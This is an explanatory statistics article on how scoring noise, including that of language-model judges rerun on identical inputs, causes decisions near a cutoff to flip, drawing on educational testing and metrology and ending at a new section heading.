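# Estimating how often judgment noise flips threshold decisions

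## What is a threshold flip, and what does a flip rate count?

Many decisions are made by comparing a score with a cutoff. For example, an examination board passes every candidate who scores 60 or more, and a laboratory rejects a water sample if the measured mercury exceeds the legal limit. Judges, whether human or machine, do not always give the same case the same score. A threshold flip occurs when this variation moves the score across the cutoff, changing the decision even though the case has not changed.

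An agency has 10,000 case files and too few investigators to open them all. It uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to estimate the probability that each file involves fraud, from 0 to 100 percent. This estimate is the file's score. The agency sets a cutoff, such as 50 percent, refers every file at or above it to an investigator, and clears the rest. The next day, it runs the model on the same files with identical text and settings (a rerun), and some scores change. A drop from 83 to 79 doesn't affect what happens to a file, but a drop from 52 to 48 flips the decision from referring the file to clearing it.

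A fixed formula returns the same judgment until someone changes it. Olivier Sibony recommended algorithms for this consistency in *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview about the 2021 book *Noise*. Language models are less consistent because they usually pick each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely remove the inconsistency. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did so for four models, had each repeat the same judgments ten times, and found changed verdicts from all four.

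Judgment noise is the variation in the score a judge gives the same case when nothing relevant to the case has changed. The expected score is the average score over all possible reruns and all acceptable rewordings of the file or the question. Nobody can observe it directly, but averaging more judgments gives a closer estimate.

The standard deviation measures how widely single scores scatter around that average (it is the square root of the average squared distance). Suppose the fraud model's noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and follows the usual bell curve. For a file with an expected score of 54, about two-thirds of the runs land between 49 and 59, and about 79 percent land at 50 or above. So the agency refers this file on most days and clears it on roughly one day in five. A file with an expected score of 80 would flip only if a score missed by six standard deviations, which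 practically never happens. The files likely to flip are the borderline ones, whose expected scores lie within about two standard deviations of the cutoff, here between 40 and 60.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a model called Jev judged the same material five times, each time giving the probability that an answer met a grading criterion. On one set of chemistry answers, 2.9 percent of the verdicts changed at least once, and every change was on an item whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

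People often quote reliability instead of the noise itself. Reliability is the share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) in observed scores that comes from differences between cases rather than from noise. Lee (2005), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model*, analyzed a state science test taken by 4,178 tenth graders. Their scores had a standard deviation of 9.57 points, and Lee estimated the noise in a single student's score at 3.73 points. The squares of these numbers are 91.6 and 13.9, so noise made up 15 percent of the variance and the reliability was 0.85.

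Reliability depends on the caseload as well as the judge. If the expected scores of the 10,000 files have a standard deviation of 20 points, the fraud model's 5 points of noise give a reliability of 0.94. If a clerk first removes the obvious files, so that the expected scores of the rest have a standard deviation of only 5 points, reliability drops to 0.50 even though the model's noise is unchanged.

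### A judge can be steady and wrong

In the same interview, Daniel Kahneman, Sibony's co-author, defined bias as the average error and noise as the variability of the errors. The book also uses "noise" for disagreement between people who ought to be interchangeable, such as two judges sentencing for the same crime. Here, judgment noise means only the variability in one judge's judgments of one case.

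In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe teams of friends at a shooting range, each team sharing a rifle. One team's shots cluster tightly, well away from the bull's-eye, so anyone watching could predict where the next one will land. That team would score perfectly on a flip rate, which measures consistency rather than accuracy. A fraud model that returned 10 percent for every file would also score perfectly, even though it would never find any fraud.

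Less extreme versions matter more in practice. Suppose the model takes 20 points off any file with a professionally written cover letter, so a file that should score 65 has an expected score of 45. With 5 points of noise, the agency refers the file in about 16 percent of runs, and those flips are its only correct decisions on the file. Without noise, it would wrongly clear the file every time, so the decision would be perfectly repeatable but slightly less accurate.

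There is evidence that language model judges can be consistent but biased. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, found the models "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". The best model beat the benchmark, the typical gap between two trained human raters, on one of four essay sets. More repetitions would not have helped, because they only give a more precise estimate of the biased average. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) compared how stable judges are when only irrelevant features change with how well they respond when the quality being judged changes. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first measure scored 0.319 on the second. I would not read much into the exact gap, since the two indices are different, but it suggests that a stable judge is not necessarily a good one.

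### Four counts under one name

If the model refers a file in 80 percent of runs, researchers have at least four ways to measure how unstable that decision is, and several of these measures are called "flip rate".

The most direct way to measure flips is to run the file twice and see whether the decisions agree. They differ if the first run ends in a referral and the second in a clearance (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), or the other way round (another 0.16), so the pairwise flip rate is 32 percent. In general, it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that end in a referral. An auditor wants to know whether a second run would give the same decision, and the pairwise rate measures this. "Flip rate" without a qualifier will mean the pairwise rate. Ayyagari also uses it, counting the share of all pairs of runs that disagree.

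One can also ask how often a single run departs from the usual decision. For this file that is 20 percent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each, and defined the flip rate as the share of trials outside the majority verdict. The mean was 13.6 percent. Yagubyan then glosses this as roughly one in seven evaluations changing on a rerun, which is the pairwise question, and the pairwise answer is higher. Two runs disagree at least as often as one run departs from the majority, and at most twice as often, so the figure for reruns lies somewhere between 13.6 and 27 percent. (One task reached 56 percent, which would be impossible with two outcomes. The models could also declare a tie.)

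A third count includes every case whose decision changed at least once in K runs. The file is left out only if it is referred in every run or cleared in every run, so with five runs the probability that it is counted is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵, or 67 percent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) counted this way in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They put 500 hard legal questions to three models 20 times each and called a model unstable on a question if even one answer differed from the rest. The share of unstable questions ranged from 10.6 percent for Claude 3.5 to 50.4 percent for Gemini 1.5. This method counts a question that split 19 to 1 the same as one that split 14 to 6.

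The probability of a change climbs with the number of runs, while the other two rates stay where they are:

| Share of runs that refer the file | Two runs disagree | One run departs from the usual decision | Any change in 5 runs | Any change in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 95% | 10% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 80% | 32% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 94% | almost 100% |

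All these figures assume the runs are independent. If a provider stores an earlier answer and serves it again, the measured rates are too low. Ayyagari could not rule out this kind of caching.

The fourth count, the misclassification rate, compares a single run's decision with the one the expected score would give. The 80 percent figure does not determine this rate. If the noise is symmetric, the expected score lies on the same side of the cutoff as most of the runs, and the rate is again 20 percent. But suppose the model gives the file 55 in four runs out of five and 10 in the fifth, where its output favors an innocent explanation. The average is 46, which is below the cutoff, so the file would be cleared on its expected score. Four runs in five would refer it, so the misclassification rate is 80 percent.

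No fixed factor converts one count into another across a whole caseload, and the choice of count can even reverse which of two judges ranks as more stable. For example, a judge that decides 10 percent of the files by coin toss and never changes its decision on the others has a pairwise flip rate of 5 percent, and 20 runs will show a change on 10 percent of the files. A second judge reaches its usual decision 95 percent of the time on 40 percent of the files and never changes its decision on the rest. Its pairwise rate is lower, at 3.8 percent, yet 20 runs will show a change on about 26 percent of the files.

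Ayyagari's first pilot study shows the size of the effect in real data. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 comparisons ten times each. Two runs disagreed 6.4 percent of the time, and the verdict changed at least once on 20 percent of the comparisons. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme reported 50.4 percent for the older Gemini, so the improvement looks eightfold by the first figure and two-and-a-half-fold by the second. Even the second overstates the improvement, because ten runs catch fewer changes than the twenty Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, and their legal questions came from cases on which the appeal judges had split.

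Other studies use a different baseline. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) counts how often a judge's decision on a corrupted copy of a text differs from its decision on the clean version, so its flip rate includes both ordinary rerun noise and the effect of the corruption. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) separates the two by first running the identical prompt three times and measuring how often pairs of those runs disagree. To compare published flip rates, readers need to know what each rate counts, how many runs it used, and what changed between the runs.

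### The same quantities in testing and metrology

Educational testers worked out most of this decades ago. Their term is decision consistency, or classification consistency, meaning the share of candidates who would get the same result on two equivalent versions of an exam. Wolkowitz and Smith (2024), in *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates*, compute it for one candidate by adding the chance of passing both versions to the chance of failing both. For a candidate who passes 80 percent of the time, that gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.32 is the pairwise flip rate. Under the American testing profession's *Standards*, testers should provide such an estimate whenever a test sorts people into categories. Because candidates remember the first sitting, testers mostly have to infer the figure from a single sitting with a statistical model. With a language model,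 one can start afresh and run the same file again.

Classification accuracy is agreement with the classification that a candidate's true score would give. In testing, the true score is the average over endless hypothetical retests. It is much like the expected score here and can be biased in the same way. Lee expects accuracy to be higher than consistency in most cases. For the 80 percent candidate with a true score above the pass mark, accuracy is 0.80 and consistency is 0.68. A testing company that reports only accuracy will therefore look better than one that reports consistency.

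Wolkowitz and Smith also give an example in which the overall flip rate obscures a large difference between candidates who first passed and those who first failed. Of 100 candidates, 90 pass twice, five fail twice, two pass and then fail, and three fail and then pass. The flip rate is 5 percent. Of the 92 who passed at first, two would fail on a second attempt, a reversal rate among positives of 2.2 percent. Of the eight who failed at first, three would pass, or 37.5 percent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts the agreement expected by chance, is 0.64 for the same 100 candidates, and a reader who saw only that number might think the exam is poor.

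Work in metrology, the science of measurement, mainly concerns misclassification. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines false acceptance as passing an item that violates the specification, and false rejection as turning away one that meets it. In the guide's example, a factory makes 100 resistors, of which 10 are out of tolerance. Inspection passes one of those 10 and rejects seven of the 90 good ones. The guide treats false acceptance as a "false positive", whereas in the fraud example a false positive is an unwarranted referral, so the labels need checking before applying a figure from one setting to another.

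Metrologists also use the actual value of the quantity as their reference and assume that the laboratory has corrected for every significant systematic error it knows of. Few users of a fraud model could say they have done the same. The guide also observes that wrong decisions are most likely close to the limits, so a process that rarely produces items there gives the inspector few chances to make them. This applies to fraud models too.

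## How do noise and the number of cases near the cutoff determine the flip rate?

The flip rate of a caseload depends on how much the judge's scores scatter and on how many cases lie close enough to the cutoff for that scatter to change the decision. Knowing the judge's scatter is therefore not enough to predict the rate. The rate for a caseload is the average of the rates for its cases, so the calculation starts with a single case.

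### A single file

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a file's expected score lies a distance d above the cutoff. A run clears the file only if the noise takes more than d off the score. The probability that a run refers the file is therefore

p = Φ(d/σ)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 0.50 and Φ(1) is 0.84. Two independent runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), as for any file.

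The formula depends only on the ratio d/σ, so a file 4 points from the cutoff under a judge with 5 points of noise is as likely to flip as a file 8 points away under a judge with 10. The table gives the results for several distances, with the matching expected scores for the fraud model, which has a cutoff of 50 and 5 points of noise.

| Distance from the cutoff, d/σ | Expected score | One run refers the file | Two runs disagree | One run is misclassified |
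|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 69% | 43% | 31% |
| 1 | 55 | 84% | 27% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 57.5 | 93% | 12% | 7% |
| 2 | 60 | 98% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 65 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The flip rate is symmetric around the cutoff, so a file at 45 flips as often as a file at 55. The rate falls slowly at first as distance from the cutoff increases. At half a standard deviation, the decision is still not much more reliable than a coin toss, but between one and two standard deviations the flip rate drops by a factor of six.

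The misclassification and disagreement columns are equal at the cutoff. Far from the cutoff, the disagreement rate is nearly double the misclassification rate, because either of the two runs could have misclassified the case.

### A case exactly on the cutoff

Better measurement does not help a case exactly on the cutoff. Jiang and Yang (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* for a common manufacturing decision, in which a buyer judges whether a supplier's process reliably makes parts within specification. The usual measure is the capability index, which is the distance from the average part to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations of the parts. Buyers often require an index of at least 1.33, which puts the nearer limit at least four standard deviations from the average.

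The buyer has to estimate the index from a sample, typically of 20 to 50 parts, and another sample would give a different estimate. For a sample of n parts, the estimate scatters around the true index with a standard deviation of about σ_C/√n, where σ_C is a constant for a given process. Jiang and Yang show that the probability of approval approaches

Φ(√n (C − 1.33)/σ_C)

where C is the true index. This is the formula for a single file again, with C − 1.33 as the distance d and σ_C/√n as the noise. If C is exactly 1.33, the distance is zero, and the probability of approval tends to one half however many parts the buyer measures. (The proof excludes a process whose average lies exactly midway between the two limits, where the index has a kink and the result can fail.)

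A larger sample narrows the range of processes whose approval is uncertain. Jiang and Yang define a band of true values for which the probability of approval stays within a chosen distance of one half, and they show that its width shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the band therefore takes four times as many parts. Their approximation for σ_C is √(1/9 + C²/2). At C = 1.33 this gives 1.00, which matches their simulation, although the paper prints 1.05. With 32 parts, the noise in the index is about 0.18, and processes with a true index between 1.18 and 1.48 have a 20 to 80 percent chance of approval. With 128 parts, the range of true values is 1.26 to 1.40.

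Jiang and Yang also looked at how many real cases lie in such a range. Their data covered 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, with 32 measurements of each. For every dimension, they drew 32 values at random from its own measurements, allowing repeats, then recalculated the index and noted whether it passed. They did this 5,000 times per dimension. For the median dimension, the decision practically never changed. But 7.84 percent of the dimensions had what they call a flip rate above 20 percent, and 4.77 percent had one above 30 percent.

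Their flip rate is the share of resamples that go against the more common decision. At a flip rate of 20 percent, two runs disagree 32 percent of the time, and at 30 percent they disagree 42 percent of the time. Fewer than one dimension in twelve was seriously unstable, and for those a new sample would have reversed the decision about a third of the time or more.

The single-case formula predicts a flip rate above 20 percent only for dimensions within 0.15 of the cutoff. Of the 880 dimensions, 51 had an estimated index in that range, but resampling found 69 with a flip rate above 20 percent. Some dimensions are probably noisier than the formula assumes, since it relies on normally distributed measurements and 298 dimensions failed a normality test.

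### From one file to the whole caseload

To get the rate for a caseload, one averages the single-file rates. Let f(t) be the density of expected scores, meaning the share of all files per point of score around t, and let c be the cutoff. Then

flip rate = ∫ 2 Φ((t − c)/σ) [1 − Φ((t − c)/σ)] f(t) dt

The integral sums the chance of a flip at each possible expected score, weighted by how many files have that score. Lee does the same calculation candidate by candidate, averaging each exam candidate's chance of getting the same grade twice.

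Evaluating the integral requires the density at every score. An approximation that needs the density only at the cutoff starts from the fact that two runs disagree exactly when the cutoff falls between their scores.

If noise adds 4 points to a file's score in one run and takes 2 points off in another, the two scores are 6 points apart. The runs disagree when the first score is at least 50 and the second is below 50, which happens if the file's expected score is at least 46 but below 52. This pair of errors therefore flips every file in a window 6 points wide. If there are 200 files per point of score in that region, it flips 1,200 of them. A pair of errors only 1 point apart would flip 200.

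The width of the window is always the gap between the two errors. Averaging over all the pairs of errors that the judge might make gives the first-order rule:

flip rate ≈ f(c) · E|ε₁ − ε₂|

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors in the two runs, and E|ε₁ − ε₂| is the average gap between two scores for the same case. The flip rate is about the density at the cutoff times this average gap. The approximation is "first-order" because it treats the density as constant near the cutoff.

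Statisticians know the average gap between two independent draws as the Gini mean difference, and they often use it to describe inequality of incomes. *The Zaporozhets-Tarasov Inequality for an Arbitrary Planar Convex Body* (2026), a paper on geometry, includes a short proof of the standard formula for it, which connects the rule to the integral. The proof holds the two scores still and slides the cutoff along the scale. The distance between two scores is the total length of the stretch in which a cutoff would separate them. Taking averages on both sides gives

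E|X − Y| = 2 ∫ F(x) [1 − F(x)] dx

for two independent draws X and Y with distribution function F. The right-hand side is what remains of the caseload integral when f is constant and one takes it outside. So the rule is exact for a flat density, whatever the shape of the noise.

For bell-curve noise the average gap has a simple value. The difference between two independent errors also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2 σ, and the average size of a bell-curve error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, of its standard deviation. Multiplying these gives 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ. The same constant appears in *Derivation of wealth distributions from biased exchange of money* (2021), which uses it to work out how unequal a simulated economy becomes. The rule for normal noise is therefore

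flip rate ≈ 1.13 σ f(c)

The misclassification rate follows from a similar argument. A single run gives the wrong decision when the cutoff falls between the file's expected score and its observed score. The distance between those scores is the size of the error, |ε|, so the rate is about f(c) · E|ε|, or 0.80σf(c) for normal noise. With normal noise and a smooth caseload, the flip rate is √2 times the misclassification rate, though this ratio does not hold in general. Under those conditions, an auditor who finds that 14 percent of decisions change on a rerun can infer that about 10 percent of single decisions differ from those the expected scores would give.

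Suppose that 200 of the agency's 10,000 files have expected scores between 50 and 51, and that each nearby one-point step has about as many. The density at the cutoff is then 0.02 per point. With 5 points of noise, a second run would change the decision on about 11.3 percent of the files (1,130), and a single run would misclassify about 800. If instead nearly all the files were obviously innocent, and only 20 had expected scores in each one-point step around 50, a second run of the same model with the same noise would change about 113 decisions.

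In the example, if the density is flat, files within one standard deviation of the cutoff produce 73 percent of the flips, and those within two produce 97 percent. This is why the limit for "borderline" is two standard deviations.

### Trying the rule on real data

The capability data allow a rough test of the rule. Of the 880 dimensions, 100 had an index within 0.29 of the cutoff, so the density there is about 0.195 per unit of the index. With noise of 0.177, the rule predicts that a second sample would change 3.9 percent of the decisions. Jiang and Yang do not report an average pairwise rate, but their percentiles imply that it is at least 3.4 percent. One of those percentiles shows that, for a tenth of the dimensions, the minority decision came up in about 10 percent of resamples or more. The prediction is therefore at least plausible.

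Lee's science test offers a closer comparison. Lee sorted the students into four categories, using made-up cutoffs at 15, 30 and 45 points. When cutoffs lie well apart, their contributions to the flip rate add up. If the scores follow a bell curve with the test's mean of 35.7 and standard deviation of 9.57, the densities at the three cutoffs are about 0.4, 3.5 and 2.6 percent of students per point, or 6.5 percent together. With noise of 3.73 points, the average gap between two scores for the same student is 4.2 points. Multiplying this gap by the combined density gives a flip rate of about 27 percent.

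Lee used three much more elaborate methods to estimate the same figure, the share of students who would land in a different category, and got 27.3, 27.9 and 29.1 percent. The agreement is partly luck, since the real scores have a longer tail at the low end than a bell curve does. It also confirms only the arithmetic, since all three methods use data from a single sitting.

### Checking the rule against an exact result

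There is one case in which nobody needs an approximation. Suppose the expected scores themselves follow a bell curve, the noise does too, and the cutoff is at the median, so that half the cases fall on each side. The flip rate is then

arccos(ρ)/π

where ρ is the reliability. The formula uses reliability because ρ is also the correlation between the scores from two runs. The runs share the case's expected score and nothing else, so the part of the variance they have in common is the part that comes from differences between cases.

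The arccosine can be pictured as the angle between two lines drawn through the center of a round cloud of points, which is dense in the middle and thins out equally in all directions. Each point's positions along the two lines, measured from the center, behave like scores from two runs, measured from the median. Their correlation is the cosine of the angle between the lines. The two positions have opposite signs only for points in two wedges, each as wide as that angle. Because the cloud is equally dense in every direction, the wedges contain a share of the points equal to the angle divided by 180 degrees. A reliability of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees, so the share is 25.8/180, or 14.4 percent.

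Mathematicians usually call this Sheppard's formula, although *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) says Stieltjes proposed it earlier. O'Donnell and Tan (2012) apply it to majority votes in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, and *On the Approximability of Max-Cut on 3-Colorable Graphs* (2026) states it as a step toward a result about dividing networks. For cutoffs away from the median, the 2026 paper also defines a function that gives the probability that two correlated bell-curve scores both fall below given points. If a share μ of cases falls below the cutoff, the flip rate is twice the difference between μ and the probability that both scores fall below it. That probability has no equally simple formula, so a computer has to evaluate it.

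The same geometric argument gives the misclassification rate for a cutoff at the median. The correlation between an observed score and the expected score is √ρ, where ρ is the reliability, so the rate is arccos(√ρ)/π. For a reliability of 0.90, arccos(√ρ) is 18.4 degrees and the rate is 10.2 percent.

The first-order rule can be computed with the density of either expected scores or observed scores. The derivation uses expected scores. The density of observed scores is lower at the median because noise spreads the scores out. The table compares both versions with the exact answer.

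| Reliability | Exact flip rate | Rule, density of observed scores | Rule, density of expected scores | Exact misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 31.8% | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.70 | 25.3% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 18.5% |
| 0.80 | 20.5% | 20.1% | 22.5% | 14.8% |
| 0.90 | 14.4% | 14.2% | 15.0% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.3% | 7.2% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 3.2% |

The density of observed scores gives the better answer in every row, even though the derivation uses the density of expected scores. Flips come from a neighborhood around the cutoff, so the right density is an average over that neighborhood, weighted by the single-file flip probabilities. The curve of these weights has a standard deviation of 0.91σ. The observed density is almost the same average, because noise blurs the density of expected scores with a standard deviation of σ. Anyone who has run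 the judge once can also draw a histogram of the observed scores, whereas the expected scores can't be observed.

However, putting the observed scores into the single-file formula as if they were expected scores would count the noise twice, once in the spread of the scores and again in the formula. For a reliability of 0.90, this would give 13.7 percent instead of 14.4. Lee describes this bias in estimates for exams and recommends a correction, which raised the figure for the science test from 27.3 to 27.9 percent.

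The table also shows that the flip rate falls slowly as reliability improves. At a reliability of 0.90, one decision in seven would still change. Raising reliability to 0.95 removes about half of the noise variance, but the flip rate falls by only 30 percent because it depends on the standard deviation of the noise. At the median of a normal caseload, the rule with the observed density reduces to 0.45√(1 − ρ), so a flip rate below 5 percent requires a reliability of almost 0.99.

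These figures assume that the cutoff is in the most crowded part of the scale, so they are close to a worst case for a bell-shaped caseload. Real caseloads may not be bell-shaped. Lee calls the assumption that two sets of exam scores jointly follow a bell curve "somewhat untenable", and a fraud model that scores most files near zero would violate it badly. In such cases, the density at the actual cutoff is a better guide to the flip rate than the reliability.

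### The same calculation in metrology

Metrologists write the problem down in more general terms. The OIML guide starts with two densities. One, g₀(η), describes the process and gives the probability that an item has the true value η. The other, h(ηₘ|η), describes the instrument and gives the probability of the reading ηₘ when the true value is η. Multiplying them gives the joint density of true values and readings:

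f(η, ηₘ) = g₀(η) h(ηₘ|η)

The plane under this two-dimensional surface divides into four regions, according to whether the true value meets the specification and whether the reading passes. The volume over the region where bad items pass is the guide's global consumer's risk, and the volume over the region where good items fail is its global producer's risk. Each risk is named for the party that usually bears the cost. The misclassification rate is the sum of the two volumes.

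In the guide's resistor example, the nominal resistance is 1,500 ohms, and the specification allows 0.2 ohms either way. The resistances have a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, and the meter has a noise of 0.04 ohms. With these values, these integrals give the one false acceptance and seven false rejections per 100 resistors. About 1 percent of the accepted resistors are bad, while 44 percent of the rejected ones are good.

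The first-order rule gives a close estimate with much less calculation. The density of resistors at each limit is 0.83 per ohm, so each limit should contribute 0.80 × 0.04 × 0.83, or 2.6 percent, for a total of 5.3 percent. The guide's total of 8 percent is higher mostly because its factory accepts only readings within 0.18 ohms of the nominal value, a safety margin that rejects more good resistors to ship fewer bad ones.

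In the guide's second example, the density is steep near the limit. A manufacturer wants the wobble of its ball bearings to stay below 2 micrometers. The average wobble is 1 micrometer, the distribution has a long right tail, and 4.2 percent of the bearings exceed the limit. The test noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 micrometers. Near the limit, the density falls by nearly half over that distance, so treating it as constant looks risky.

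Even so, the first-order rule gives a misclassification rate of 2.3 percent, and evaluating the integrals with the cutoff at the limit itself gives 2.5 percent. The rule's total is nearly right because the slope of the distribution has opposite effects on the two sides of the limit. There are more good bearings just below the limit than the rule assumes, and fewer bad ones just above it. The rule is badly wrong about the split, however. It predicts equal numbers of both kinds of error, but about 1.7 percent of all bearings fail when they should pass, and 0.8 percent pass when they should fail.

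### Where the rule goes wrong

A steady slope therefore causes little error, but the rule can fail completely if the density bends or jumps within about one standard deviation of the cutoff. Suppose half the agency's files have an expected score of 45 and the other half have 55. The density at 50 is zero, so the rule predicts no flips, but the true flip rate is 27 percent because every file is one standard deviation from the cutoff. If every file had an expected score of exactly 50, the density there would be infinite and the true flip rate would be 50 percent.

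Less artificial versions of this problem occur when someone has already filtered the cases. Once the clerk has removed the obvious files, the reliability is only 0.50. If the remaining expected scores follow a bell curve centered on 50, the first row of the table of reliabilities applies. The density of expected scores predicts a flip rate of 45 percent, but the exact rate is 33 percent. The density of observed scores gives a better prediction because those scores already include the noise. It would also help with the two clumps of files, where it predicts 27 percent, which is correct to the nearest percent. It helps less when a model gives its scores in round numbers, because the histogram then depends on the rounding.

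When noise differs from case to case, the rule should use the average gap among cases near the cutoff, because the average over the whole caseload can be far off. Suppose the fraud model has 1 point of noise on obviously innocent files and 9 points on ambiguous ones. If there are equally many of both, the average noise is 5 points. But the files near the cutoff are the ambiguous ones, so the rule should use 9 points, which gives a flip rate 80 percent higher than 5 points would.

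A capability index C estimated from the same number of parts is noisier for better processes, because σ_C is √(1/9 + C²/2), which increases with C. Jiang and Yang list 1.00, 1.33 and 1.67 as common thresholds. The noise is 57 percent larger at 1.67 than at 1.00, so a single noise figure for the whole factory would be wrong for at least one of these thresholds.

Even when noisy and quiet cases are evenly mixed at every score, it matters how their noise is averaged. The average gap is proportional to the standard deviation, so the correct input to the rule is the ordinary mean of the standard deviations. Researchers usually average the variances and then take the square root, as Lee does for the exam. If half the files near the cutoff have a noise standard deviation of 2 points and the other half have 8, the mean is 5 points, but the square root of the average variance is 5.8, which would overstate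 the flip rate by 17 percent.

The shortcut of 1.13σ fails for a similar reason when the noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The standard deviation squares each error, so a few huge ones can dominate it, while the average gap counts them only in proportion to their size. *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026) examines how the tails determine which of the two measures is larger. Its proof of the formula for the average gap assumes only that the average size of the variable is finite, so the average gap can be finite even when the standard deviation is infinite.

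Suppose that the fraud model gives a file the same score in 19 runs out of 20, and in the remaining run misreads a table and scores it 60 points lower. The standard deviation of this noise is 13 points, so the 1.13σ shortcut puts the average gap between two runs at almost 15 points. But two runs usually agree exactly, so the actual average gap is 5.7 points. The shortcut would therefore predict about two and a half times too many flips, assuming the density is flat enough for the rule to work.

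When the density is flat and σ is known, the shortcut 1.13σf(c) may be much too high, but it cannot be more than about 2 percent too low. The average gap equals four times the covariance between a score and its percentile rank. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the gap is at most 1.155σ. Noise that is equally likely to take any value in a range reaches this maximum.

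Heavy tails also shift the flips to files that score far from the cutoff. With the occasional 60-point error, a file that normally scores 80 will fall to 20 in one run out of 20, and two runs will disagree on it 9.5 percent of the time. Under a bell curve with 5 points of noise, the same file would practically never flip. A window 60 points wide covers most of the scale, so the density at the cutoff is a poor measure of how many files are at risk. A study that reran only the files with scores close to 50 would miss nearly all of these flips.

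## How does the flip rate change when the cutoff moves?

If the noise stays the same, the overall flip rate roughly follows the density of cases at the cutoff, so a cutoff in a thin tail produces few flips. It also produces few positive decisions, and a second run may reverse a large share of them.

### Strict cutoffs

Suppose the scores of the agency's 10,000 files follow a bell curve with a reliability of 0.90. If the agency refers the top half, a second run changes 14.4 percent of the decisions. If it has only enough investigators for the top 1 percent, the flip rate is 0.9 percent, even though the agency would clear about 46 of the 100 files referred on the first run and refer about 46 others.

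| Share of files referred | Cutoff, in standard deviations above the mean | Two runs disagree | Referred files that a second run would clear | Cleared files that a second run would refer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 14.4% | 14% | 14% | 0.71 |
| 16% | 1.00 | 8.6% | 27% | 5% | 0.68 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.6% | 36% | 1.9% | 0.62 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.9% | 46% | 0.5% | 0.54 |

The fourth column is the reversal rate among positives. Two runs of the same judge are interchangeable, so on average as many files move from referral to clearance as move the other way. Half of all flips therefore start as referrals, which gives

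reversal rate among positives = flip rate / (2 × share of positives)

Between the first row and the last, the flip rate falls by a factor of 16 but the number of referrals falls by a factor of 50, so the reversal rate more than triples, to 46 percent. Someone under investigation would care about the reversal rate. The overall flip rate is low in the last row because 99 percent of the files are clearances, and nearly all of those are far below the cutoff.

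Referrals become less repeatable as the cutoff gets stricter because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster, so most files above a strict cutoff are only just above it. Many are there partly because an error raised their scores. At a reliability of 0.90, files with a given observed score have expected scores that are, on average, only 90 percent as far from the mean. The top 1 percent have an average observed score 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so their average expected score is 2.40 standard deviations above it. The cutoff is at 2.33, which leaves a margin of less than a quarter of the noise standard deviation. With the cutoff at the median, the margin is more than two noise standard deviations. If the agency referred only one file in a thousand, a second run would clear 56 percent of its referrals.

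A simulation in *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments* (Wan, Brennan and Lee, 2007) agrees closely with the table. They based the test on the American bar examination, with 200 multiple-choice questions and 10 essays, and gave two versions of it to 1,000 simulated candidates, repeating this 1,000 times. When the pass mark was 65 percent of the maximum score, which was close to the average score, 13.8 percent of pass/fail results differed between versions. When the pass mark was 80 percent, 4.4 percent differed.

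Wan and colleagues did not report reversal rates, but we can calculate them from their kappa values. If 1 percent of files were referred by lot, a second lottery would clear 99 percent of the referred files. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the actual reversal rate to this chance rate, so the last row of the table gives 1 − 0.46/0.99, or 0.54. On the simulated test, about 6 percent of candidates passed at the stricter mark. Working backwards from kappa, we can estimate that about 36 percent of them would have failed the other version, compared with about 14 percent of those who passed at the mark near the average.

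The contrast was sharper on their shortest test, which had 25 multiple-choice questions and two essays. Moving the pass mark from 65 to 80 percent cut the flip rate from 30 to 13 percent but raised the reversal rate among those who passed from about 30 to about 65 percent.

In the same simulation, with the pass mark at half the maximum score, adding three essays to the shortest test raised the flip rate from 15.3 to 16.9 percent, even though a longer test is more reliable. The simulated candidates earned a smaller share of the available points on the longer test, so the pass mark moved from about the 16th percentile of scores to the 21st, where more candidates have scores close to it. Kappa nonetheless improved, from 0.35 to 0.47. Comparing two judges' flip rates at the same nominal cutoff could likewise make the more reliable judge look worse, because many more scores may lie near 50 percent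 on one judge's scale than on the other's.

School selection gives a rough example. According to a summary on Hoagies' Gifted, a website on gifted education, David Lohman and Katrina Korb found that about half of the students who score in the top 3 percent one year are not in the top 3 percent the next. Some of those students really did change relative to their classmates, so this is not a measurement of judgment noise. But under the bell-curve model, a correlation of 0.84 between the two years' scores is enough to produce that much turnover, and tests with a reliability of 0.90 would produce turnover of about 40 percent even with no real change.

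### Other shapes of caseload

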